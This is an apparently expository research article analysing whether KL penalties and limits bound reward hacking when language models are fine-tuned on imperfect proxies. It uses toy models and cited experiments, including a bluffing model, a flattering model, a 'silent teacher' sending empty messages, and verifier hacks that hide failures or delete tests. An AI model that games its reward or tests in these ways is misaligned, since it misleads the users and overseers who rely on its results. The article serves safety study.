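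Such steps are impossible only if the two gradients point the same way at every setting of the weights inside the ball. With billions of weights and an imperfect proxy, that is very unlikely unless something about the network forces the gradients to align.

A network may be unable to make the trade that the proxy misjudges. Suppose that a network gave admissions and bluffs equal probability, whatever its weights. If it answered correctly with probability a, its expected true reward and expected proxy reward would both be 2a + (1 − a)/2. The proxy's mistake would do no harm, because the network could not bluff more while admitting ignorance less.

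This cannot happen for unrestricted policies, because rewards that agree on a small patch of policies must agree everywhere. It can happen for a network, so limited parameters might offer an escape even though a small radius does not. However, it is hard to see why a real network's limitations would match its reward model's errors. A reward model is usually a language model too, so a policy network of similar size can presumably learn most of the distinctions the reward model makes.

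Training may use far fewer directions than the weights allow. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning often changes a language model's weights in a low-rank and roughly linear way, with a few leading directions explaining much of the change in performance. But even a rank-one change to a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 8,191 free parameters, and two are enough for the gradients to point in different directions.

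The paper's own method treats reward hacking as drift away from a trusted, low-dimensional learning trajectory and projects each gradient back onto that trajectory. This limits which directions the model can move in, whereas a KL limit restricts only how far it moves. The projection removes the hackable steps only if the trusted directions exclude them.

### Comparing only two policies

A developer who will deploy either the base model or the fine-tuned one may care about only those two policies. An imperfect proxy can easily be unhackable over two policies, since it only has to avoid ranking them in the wrong order.

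Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their method of repairing a proxy with preferences. Once the trained policy stops changing from one round of repair to the next, the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable on a set of two policies: the reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. The main step of the proof shows that the optimal policy's true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Its repaired reward is also at least as high, because the policy is optimal for that reward, so the two rewards cannot rank the pair in opposite orders.

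The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Preferences contain no noise and depend on regret, a measure of how far the chosen actions fall short of the best available ones.
- The evaluators compare every behaviour that one policy can produce with every behaviour that the other can produce, and there are finitely many of these.
- The repaired reward agrees with all of those comparisons.
- The method always collects its preferences between these two policies, and the terms that discourage corrections to the proxy fade to zero over time.

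Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the regret assumption strong for their experiments, in which they sampled noisy preferences from a simulation. They also note that training may not find the optimal policy. For a language model, the second assumption cannot be met, because a softmax model can produce every possible response and the evaluators would have to compare each one with every other.

Still, none of the assumptions limits how far the trained policy may be from the reference policy. The guarantee comes from the comparisons and from having only two policies to rank.

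The guarantee is also weaker than "unhackable" suggests, because it is only that the trained policy is no worse than the reference policy, which may itself be bad.

The bluffing example shows that closeness to the base policy matters little when we compare only two policies. The base policy gives each response a third of the time. The optimal policy under penalized training at β = 1 answers correctly 67% of the time, admits ignorance 9% of the time and bluffs 24% of the time. True reward rises from 1 to 1.42, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.27 nats. The proxy is unhackable on this pair of policies.

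On a harder question, the base policy is correct only 2% of the time and splits the rest evenly between admissions and bluffs. With the same rewards and β, the optimum bluffs 68% of the time. The true reward falls from 0.53 to 0.40 while the proxy reward rises from 0.53 to 0.83, so the proxy is hackable on this pair of policies. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, which is smaller than for the beneficial change.

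### Following a single curve

If the policies visited during training all lie on one curve, and neither reward ever falls along it, the proxy is unhackable on that curve. On the easier question, lowering β traces a curve of penalized optima that starts at the base policy, and both rewards rise along its whole length. The proxy is therefore unhackable on this curve, even though it is hackable in every KL ball around the base policy.

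On a bent curve, the two rewards need not even be equivalent. Moving two percentage points of probability from bluffs, one to correct answers and one to admissions, raises the true reward by 0.03 and leaves the proxy reward unchanged. A curve could begin with that change and then move towards correct answers, which raises both rewards.

Other curves are hackable. On the harder question, lowering β from a very high value first reduces the true reward, which reaches its lowest point at about β = 0.9. It then rises to 1.38 at β = 0.25, far above the base policy's 0.53, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. A developer who raised β from 0.25 to 1 out of caution would end up with a worse model than the base policy.

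The true reward can also rise and then fall, as in a small model that Li and colleagues analyse. The policy chooses among three actions and gets a combined reward for correctness and brevity. One action earns nothing. A brief action always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time. A careful action is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The policy initially chooses the action that earns nothing 50% of the time, the brief action 5% of the time and the careful action 45% of the time. If correctness makes up nine-tenths of the true reward and brevity one-tenth, the initial expected true reward is 0.38.

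Training without a KL penalty first shifts probability to the careful action, which increases the true reward. It then shifts almost all the probability to the brief action, because that action has the higher combined reward (1.1 against 1.01 if the two rewards are added). The true reward ends at 0.19, half its starting value. A developer who compared only the first and last policies would find the proxy hackable on that pair too.

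Distance from the pretrained model does matter on this curve, because the policies visited in training show a conflict between the two rewards only once training passes the peak in true reward. A KL limit could stop training before that peak, but the developer would need to know roughly where the peak was and would have to assume that training follows this curve.

Real fine-tuning runs use random samples of responses, so their course isn't known in advance, and two runs with the same settings can take different paths. Two rewards that agree along each path may still disagree about how a policy on one path compares with a policy on another.

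An imperfect proxy can be unhackable if we compare only a few policies or confine training to a path or surface where the proxy and the true reward happen to agree. A KL limit does neither, and in the full ball around a softmax model, its radius affects only how much true reward a bad step can lose.

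## How much harm a KL limit still allows

The definition of hackability covers every pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, however small the difference in true reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest a softer test, which counts a pair only if the two policies' expected true rewards differ by more than a threshold ε. In the bluffing example, the step with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats lowers the true reward by 0.01 on a two-point scale, so it would not count at ε = 0.05.

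*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a similar definition for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. A pair of policies counts only if one scores higher than the other by more than ε in the model and lower by more than ε in the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model error of δ, no such pair exists if the agent plans fewer than about √(ε/δ) steps ahead.

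For proxy rewards, the definition that applies ε only to the true reward is safer. Training follows small gains in the proxy, so a change that raises the proxy reward by 0.001 and lowers the true reward by 1 is dangerous. The two-sided definition excludes this change whenever ε is 0.001 or more, and it also depends on the proxy's units. Multiplying every proxy reward by 1,000 would change which pairs count, even though the proxy would still rank all policies the same way.

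A KL limit cannot make an imperfect proxy unhackable, but a tight enough limit can guarantee that no reversal exceeds ε.

### Bounding the change in expected reward

Suppose someone sorts a model's responses into two groups, such as flattering and frank, and records only the group. Sorting discards information, so the KL divergence between the two policies' group rates cannot exceed the divergence between the policies themselves. This is the data-processing inequality. If the base policy's responses fall in the first group with probability α and the trained policy's with probability η, then

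KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ η ln(η/α) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η)/(1 − α)).

For a fixed α, the right-hand side and its slope are both zero at η = α, and its second derivative, 1/(η(1 − η)), is never below 4. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2(η − α)², which gives Pinsker's inequality:

|η − α| ≤ √(KL/2).

The same limit applies to rewards whose highest and lowest possible scores differ by a fixed amount R. For each score in that range, the probability that a response beats it changes by at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. The expected reward is the lowest score plus the integral of these probabilities over the range, so it changes by at most R√(KL/2). Rewards without an upper limit need separate treatment.

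Pinsker's inequality limits how much the expected reward can change for a given KL divergence. At 0.02 nats, the change is at most 10% of the reward's range, and at 0.5 nats it is at most half. At 2 nats or more, the inequality gives no information because the limit is at least the whole range.

Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for common behaviours but loose for rare ones. Raising a behaviour from 50% to 60% of responses requires a KL divergence of 0.0201 nats, and the inequality limits the change at that divergence to 10.03 percentage points. Raising flattery from 1% to 50%, a change of 49 points, requires 1.61 nats, at which the inequality would allow a change of 90 points.

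Any two policies in a KL ball of radius K are each within R√(K/2) of the base policy's expected true reward, where R is the range of the true reward, so they are within R√(2K) of each other. To keep every reversal below 5% of the range, a developer could set K to 0.00125 nats. This works for any proxy, even the exact opposite of the true reward. But the same inequality means the true reward can rise by at most 2.5% of its range above the base policy's, so training would achieve almost nothing. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 8 nats in their early experiment.

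### Rare behaviour

For a behaviour the base policy almost never shows, the data-processing inequality gives a much tighter limit than Pinsker's. The table lists the highest rate a hack can reach in the trained policy, given its rate in the base policy and the KL divergence.

| KL divergence (nats) | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in a million | Base rate 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
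| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |
| 13.82 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A policy can reach these rates by raising the total probability of the hack to η while keeping the relative probabilities of responses within each group unchanged. Its KL divergence then equals the right-hand side of the inequality. For example, at a base rate of one in a million, a rate of 9.5% requires a KL divergence of 0.095 × ln(95,000) + 0.905 × ln(0.905), or 1.00 nats.

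A KL limit of one nat allows a one-in-a-million hack to become almost 100,000 times more common. Making the hack rarer in the reference model helps less than one might expect, because the KL divergence needed to make it certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If safety training makes the hack a thousand times rarer, making it certain takes only 6.9 more nats.

Making a rare skill reliable takes as much KL divergence as making an equally rare hack reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same inequality to correct solutions to math problems, where a model that seldom finds the right reasoning has to move far from its starting point to find it reliably. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 90% takes at least 3.8 nats. A KL limit of 3.8 nats on that problem would also allow a hack that starts at one in a million to reach 32%.

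These figures apply to a single prompt, or to a rate and a KL divergence averaged over the same prompts. If a hack is possible on only 1% of prompts, training can make it certain on all of those prompts while the average KL over the full set is 0.14 nats. The measured KL also sets no limit on prompts outside the set where the developer measured it. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model with a safety instruction in its prompt and then tested it without one. A small KL measured with such an instruction in place would not bound the rate of unsafe responses without it.

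### What a penalty allows

Developers who use a penalty choose β and do not set the KL budget directly, but β still implies a limit. Let the proxy reward lie between 0 and 1, as it does when a verifier passes or fails each response. Training starts at the base policy, where the KL divergence is zero and the penalized objective equals the expected proxy reward, J₀. If training never lowers the penalized objective, then at every later point

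J − β × KL ≥ J₀, and so KL ≤ (J − J₀)/β ≤ 1/β.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives this bound for exact gradient ascent, which never lowers the penalized objective. Real training takes noisy steps that can lower it, but the bound still holds for any run that ends with the penalized objective at least as high as it was at the start.

At β = 0.04 the limit is 25 nats, and at β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats. Published training recipes use both values. At β = 0 there is no limit, because the objective no longer refers to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A high starting reward lowers the limit. If the verifier already accepts 60% of the base policy's responses, the proxy reward can rise by at most 0.4, so β = 0.04 allows 10 nats. As the table shows, that is still enough for a hack with a one-in-a-million probability under the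 base policy to reach a probability of 76%.

Pinsker's inequality is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats. To guarantee that, a developer would need a β above 0.5, unless the base policy already scored well.

Training will not necessarily move as far from the base policy as the penalty allows. Suppose the base policy produces a hack one time in a million, and nothing else passes the verifier. Making the hack certain adds almost 1 to the proxy reward and incurs a KL penalty of 13.82β, so it improves the regularized objective at any β below about 0.072. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.55. But if the base policy also gives correct answers 10% of the time, and these pass, making them certain adds nearly as much reward with a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats, a penalty of 0.09. The penalty then favours correct answers. It protects best on problems the model can already sometimes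 solve, and least on problems where correct answers are rarer than the hack.

In both cases the penalty depends only on how likely responses were under the base policy. As Moya and colleagues put it, the penalty bounds how much the policy changes, not in which direction. If the base policy hacks 30% of the time, a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees only that the trained policy hacks between 20% and 40% of the time. To conclude that hacking will be rare, a developer needs both a small KL divergence and a low rate of hacking in the base policy.

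### Why an imitator leaves bad acts possible

A small base rate is hard to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million responses, a developer would have to sample about 3 million responses without seeing it, and the result would hold only for the kinds of prompts tested.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, proves a minimum probability that an idealized base policy gives to some acts its human demonstrators would never commit. This policy is a Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which means it considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrators' actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and the weights then change according to how well each program predicts the data.

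The proof constructs a policy that obtains nearly the highest possible reward at a limited KL cost:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the imitator's data and that a short program can recognize.
2. For every program that the imitator considers, there is another that acts identically until the event happens and then pursues reward. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for, together with a fixed amount of code for the search.
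3. Since the event has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far. No amount of past data favours one over the other, and their weights still differ by a factor of at most 2^Δ.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least 2^−Δ to the reward-seeking behaviour. Switching to that behaviour completely costs at most Δ × ln 2 nats. (The theorem in the paper has the looser limit Δ/ln 2.)

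If Δ were 20 bits, the base rate would be about one in a million, and the switch would add 13.9 nats to the KL divergence. Nothing more would be added after that, however long the agent continued. The agent can also wait for a suitable event, because imitating its base policy adds nothing to the divergence.

More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred in it takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that program grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

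Part of the problem is that training an imitator controls the wrong divergence. Suppose a demonstrator never insults anyone, and the imitator differs only in insulting people 1% of the time. Training on demonstrations reduces the KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator, which here is only about 0.01 nats. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because the policy sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

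The theorem does not give a number for a real model. Δ includes the code for a search over possible policies, and the length of that code depends on the programming language. If Δ were 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the limit in step 4 would be 693 nats, which is more than a budget of 25 nats but less than one of 1,000. A neural network is also not a Solomonoff inductor, and Cohen and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their negative results. They reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal model of very careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason for caution as real predictors improve.

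### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a policy built on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral itself wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

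They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a fixed coefficient that worked. Either the teacher never learned anything, or it found a high-reward strategy and the reward far outweighed the penalty. They then built a policy network whose total KL over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, and trained teachers with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The teachers learned to send empty messages. These tend to draw empty replies, which the classifier scores as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages are also short, so many of them fit into one conversation and the rewards add up. The 20-nat teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added very little KL divergence. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat limit was too tight for the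 change in spacing, and the teacher trained under it sent empty messages less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89%.

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the conversation length without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher. They conclude that developers should watch total KL rather than KL per token.

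They also argue that Mixtral makes the silent pattern more likely than it was in the training data. A behaviour that becomes certain within a KL divergence of 10 nats must have a base rate of at least one in 22,000, and they doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in that many real conversations. But this calculation assumes the behaviour is nearly certain, and the 10-nat teacher had only moderate success. If a policy shows a pattern in half of its conversations, 10 nats is enough even for a pattern with a base rate of one in 2 billion. The experiment is better evidence that adopting a simple habit increases the KL divergence once, and that keeping it adds almost nothing.

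This result does not confirm the whole theory. The theory predicts that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, whereas silence is simple and happens to score well with this classifier. Condescending silence is also far from catastrophic.

### Replies and remedies

The online forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that large language models rarely find the bizarre solutions that game-playing systems of the 2010s did because modern training methods keep changes to the policy small. On this view, a model trained this way will not blow up a building to get someone out quickly unless something similar has worked for it before. But several of the methods in the post limit only the size of each update, which does not bound the total change over many updates. A commenter adds that a KL penalty mostly works at the level of sentences.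 It keeps the text natural, but the model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. A KL penalty on whole responses does penalize the decision to hack, but as with the silent teacher, it may penalize little else.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, another commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier. The commenter proposes checking that responses look normal at several scales, for instance in a short summary as well as token by token. The KL divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between full responses, by the data-processing inequality, so applying the same limit to both would add nothing. A much tighter limit on the summaries could help. If the limit were 25 nats for full responses but 1 nat for summaries, a hack that was visible in the summary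 and had a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy could occur at most 9.5% of the time.

Replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, would allow more harm. A total variation limit of 1% lets training move 1% of the probability to the response with the highest proxy reward, even if the base policy would never produce it. Any finite KL limit prevents training from giving any probability to such a response.

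Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. These requests become rare over time. With high probability, the set includes the true model of the demonstrator. If it does, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator would, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a rough substitute, such as a group of separately trained networks, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

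Even a perfect version would limit what the agent could do. One commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another notes that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps no demonstrator would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could hold back superhuman performance, and aim for a system that is "decently-superhuman" and avoids catastrophe.

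## KL-penalized training read as Bayesian inference

The bounds on harm so far cover every policy within a given KL divergence of the base model. Training with a KL penalty, however, targets a single policy for each value of β, the one that maximizes the penalized objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this policy is a Bayesian posterior, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A proxy that is hackable somewhere in every KL ball might still be harmless at these optimal policies.

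### From collapse to a posterior

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie, because any other response would lower the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent it.

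Collapse can also go further than the reward requires. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online version of their argument, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Infinitely many texts earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra. But nothing in the objective favoured variety, and the trained model settled on a narrow range of texts that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

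The penalty changes the optimum. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ], summed over all responses y.

Writing r(y) as β ln(exp(r(y)/β)) puts everything inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is the base policy reweighted by the exponentiated reward. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into a policy:

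π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π\* gives an identity that recent work such as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) still uses:

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies. So π\*, the exponential tilt of the base policy, is the unique optimum, and maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π\*. (The penalty itself measures divergence from π₀.)

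The tilt has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and their normalized product as the posterior. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the tilt unchanged, so one can shift the rewards until the highest is zero, and the likelihood then lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the tilt is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

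The coefficient β sets the strength of the evidence. If the base policy flatters 1% of the time and flattery earns one more point of reward than frankness, the optimal policy flatters 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1. Removing the penalty corresponds to an infinitely strong update (*Conditioning Predictive Models*, 2023).

### The case against the reinforcement learning frame

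Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is "not an adequate formal framework" for fine-tuning language models. They argue that models degenerate when trained to maximize reward without minimizing divergence, but that minimizing divergence works well even without maximizing reward. Their example is generative distributional control, which fits a model to an explicitly chosen target distribution and gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized training. They infer that KL-penalized training succeeds because of its divergence term.

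In their view, choosing a target distribution and finding a model that matches it are separate jobs. A developer who wants a chatbot never to curse could choose as the target the base policy with all cursing responses removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled to sum to one. Training is one way to approximate this target. Sampling from the base model, and resampling whenever a response contains a curse, produces it exactly.

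Readers of the online version disagreed about whether a developer should want such a target. One commenter wrote that a model should usually choose the output that looks best, not a random one, and that anyone who wants diversity should put it in the reward. This commenter called staying close to the original text distribution "more of a hack". Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on some complex tasks, so staying close to existing data protects against optimizing bad feedback. A third asked about models that use tools or talk with people, where one does want a decision-maker. The discussion left the choice between a decision-maker and a model of text partly a matter of philosophy.

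Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, later made the safety argument more explicit. Developers can never be certain that they have the right reward function, and human text contains a lot of information about what people want. Staying close to that text could keep an agent's reasoning understandable and prevent acts that are unthinkable for humans. The argument depends on how faithfully the base model imitates people, and Cohen and colleagues' result about Bayesian imitators is a reason to doubt that staying close to such a model rules those acts out.

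The claim that the penalty preserves diversity also needs a condition on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the tilt. Z cancels, which leaves

ln( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = ln( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e^100, or about 10^43. A posterior this concentrated barely differs from the collapsed optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

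A large β can also hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports runs with a 500-million-parameter model at β = 0.3. On one planning task, the correct solutions stayed about as varied as the starting model's. On another task, the model solved 21% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 82% for a model trained instead on rehearsed, verified solutions found during training.

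### Proxy and true reward along the curve of optima

Let λ = 1/β, so that λ rises from zero as the penalty weakens and the optimal policy moves along its curve away from the base policy. When λ increases slightly, the log probability of each response changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current average proxy reward. Responses that score above average become more common, and the others become rarer. For any quantity g that depends on the response, it follows that

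dE[g]/dλ = Cov(g, proxy reward),

where the covariance is over responses from the current policy on the curve.

Taking g to be the proxy reward gives its variance, so the proxy reward rises until all responses with nonzero probability score the same. Taking g to be the true reward gives its covariance with the proxy, so the true reward falls exactly where that covariance is negative. The proxy is therefore unhackable on the curve of optima if and only if the covariance is never negative there.

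The covariance rule explains why, on the harder bluffing question, the true reward first fell as β decreased and then recovered. Under the base policy, the covariance is −0.20, because nearly all responses are bluffs or admissions and the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. As correct answers become more common, the covariance rises and crosses zero at about β = 0.9, where the true reward is lowest. On the easier question, the covariance starts positive, at +0.33.

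The KL divergence along the curve grows at the rate λ × Var(proxy reward). Dividing the proxy reward's growth rate by this rate shows that each additional nat of KL divergence raises the proxy reward by about β points. The same nat changes the true reward by about β times the slope of a regression of true reward on proxy reward. A developer with expert scores for a sample of responses could estimate that slope, but a sample from the base policy gives the slope only at the start of the curve.

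*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same kind of rule to predict changes in behaviour. Under weak optimization, sycophancy on a prompt increases if the sycophantic responses have a higher average reward than the others. For stronger optimization, the change in the average of any behaviour g from the base policy to the optimum is exactly Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z, with the covariance taken under the base policy. As β falls, the exponential gives the highest rewards more and more weight, so the direction of the change can reverse.

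For example, suppose a base policy is frank half the time, for a reward of 1. It flatters clumsily 49% of the time, for a reward of 0, and skilfully 1% of the time, for a reward of 3. The average reward for flattery is only 0.06, and at β = 1 the optimal policy flatters 34% of the time, down from 50%. At β = 0.5 the rate rises to 55%, and at β = 0.25 it reaches 98%. A developer who saw flattery decline under a strong penalty could not conclude that it would keep declining under a weaker one.

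Such reversals cannot happen if the true and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian under the base policy. Tilting a Gaussian distribution moves its mean and leaves its variances and covariance as they were. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, its mean rises by λσ² and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so

gain in proxy reward = σ √(2 KL).

Measured in its own standard deviations, the true reward changes by √(2 KL) times its correlation with the proxy reward. At a correlation of 0.5, a KL of 2 nats raises the proxy by two standard deviations and the true reward by one. Raising the true reward by two standard deviations takes 8 nats.

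Korbak and colleagues conceded that their account did not explain why expected reward was roughly linear in the square root of KL in earlier RLHF experiments. The Gaussian calculation explains this, but it relies on an assumption about how rewards are distributed, not on the Bayesian reading. It also implies that optimizing a proxy positively correlated with the true reward never lowers the true reward, however weak the penalty. Gao and colleagues measured true-reward curves that rise and then fall, so either the assumption fails in the upper tail of the reward distribution, or training produces policies that are not optimal for any penalty strength.

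Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward the preference data can support. In their model, the responses have independent Gaussian true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them from M pairwise comparisons. A standard inequality bounds the gain in true reward by KL/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 KL). The data impose a second limit, because comparisons say nothing about responses that appear in none of them. Together,

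gain in true reward ≤ σ √( 2 min{ KL, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the probability that a given response is relevant to the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit takes over at 6.4 nats. More divergence than that cannot raise the bound, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

### A verifier that accepts every correct answer

The curve is especially simple when the proxy is a pass-or-fail verifier. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and also some accepted errors, which are responses that pass but fail the intended task. Tilting multiplies the weight of every accepted response by k = exp(1/β) and leaves the rejected ones alone. Two accepted responses therefore keep the odds they had under the base policy, at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that weakening the penalty does nothing to change this. (In a real network,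 responses share parameters, and training can shift the odds.)

Let a be the base policy's pass rate and c its probability of a correct answer. Under the tilt,

P(correct) = c / ( a + (1 − a)/k ).

The denominator shrinks as k grows, so the probability of a correct answer never falls along the curve. It approaches c/a, the share of the base policy's accepted responses that are correct. If 10% of the base policy's responses are accepted and 90% of those are correct, accuracy rises from 9% towards 90%.

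At the end of the curve, the policy is the base policy conditioned on passing the verifier. Sampling from the base model until the verifier accepts a response gives the same distribution. Its KL divergence from the base policy is −ln a, where a is the base pass rate. This is the lowest possible KL divergence for a policy that always passes, and it is 2.3 nats when the base pass rate is 10%. If a run's KL divergence on a prompt is higher than −ln a, training has changed the model in ways that passing the verifier did not require.

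GX-Chen and colleagues consider the preserved odds a defect, because a rare correct solution stays just as rare relative to a common one. They propose adjusting the rewards of all high-scoring responses so that the optimum gives them equal probability. In their experiments, this improved both quality and diversity. With a flawed verifier, however, the same adjustment would also make a one-in-a-million error that the verifier accepts as likely as a common correct answer. Under the ordinary tilt, an accepted error that started out a million times rarer than a correct answer at least stays a million times rarer.

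Preserving the odds between correct answers and hacks is much less reassuring when the base policy hacks more often than it succeeds. Suppose that on a hard prompt the base policy answers correctly once in 100,000 attempts and games the verifier once in 1,000. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of both kinds of response by 22,026, so hacks remain 100 times as common as correct answers.

| Response | Base policy | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
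|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.001% | 0.95% |
| Hack | 0.1% | 94.8% |
| Rejected | 99.9% | 4.3% |

The KL divergence is 6.4 nats. Correct answers are almost 950 times more common than before training. If a hack is no worse for the user than an ordinary wrong answer, training has improved the model.

But suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an ordinary failure 0 and a hack −1, perhaps because the hack hides the failure or deletes the tests. Training then lowers the expected true reward from about −0.001 to −0.94. More generally, if a hack is worth −d, training raises the expected true reward only if d is below c/h, where c and h are the base rates of correct answers and hacks. Here that threshold is 0.01, so training on this prompt is harmful even if a hack is only slightly worse than a failure.

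The choice of β doesn't affect whether training raises or lowers the average true reward on a prompt. Training only moves probability from rejected responses to accepted ones. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so each group's average true reward is the same for every β. A weaker penalty therefore always helps on a prompt where accepted responses are better on average under the base policy, and any finite β does harm where they are worse.

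True reward can still show the familiar rise and fall when the training set has both kinds of prompt. Suppose we add an easy prompt that the base policy solves 10% of the time and that has no hacks available. If hacks are worth −1, the average true reward over the two prompts starts at 0.05, rises to 0.36 at β = 0.3 and drops to 0.03 at β = 0.1. The easy prompt's pass rate climbs first because it started higher. A developer who saw only the average might blame too much optimization in general, when a single hackable prompt caused the drop.

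### Rare responses that the proxy overrates

Dandapanthula and colleagues use the exponential tilt to find when rare bad responses take over in their toy model. If the base policy gives bad responses with probability ε and the proxy scores them above good ones by a margin γ, the optimum gives them half of the probability at

β = γ / ln( (1 − ε)/ε ),

and more than half at any smaller β. With a margin of one point, the takeover happens at β = 0.145 if bad responses start at one in 1,000, and at 0.072 if they start at one in a million. Making them a thousand times rarer only halves the β at which they take over. The true reward falls along the entire curve, because the proxy and the true reward always have a negative covariance.

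Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen3.8-27B. A user first expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the model could give either that answer or the correct one. The same model acted as judge, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. With only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the tilt exactly instead of training towards it. The error rate rose from 3.1% in the original model to 37.7% at β = 0.25 (4 in the paper's inverse notation). Because the tilt was calculated, imperfect training cannot explain the increase.

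The proposed remedy is to correct the evidence before optimization starts. An expert labels some responses, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge. If the labelled responses come from the base model, they include few of the rare ones that matter. After 256 such labels, the error rate in the trivia test was still above 33%.

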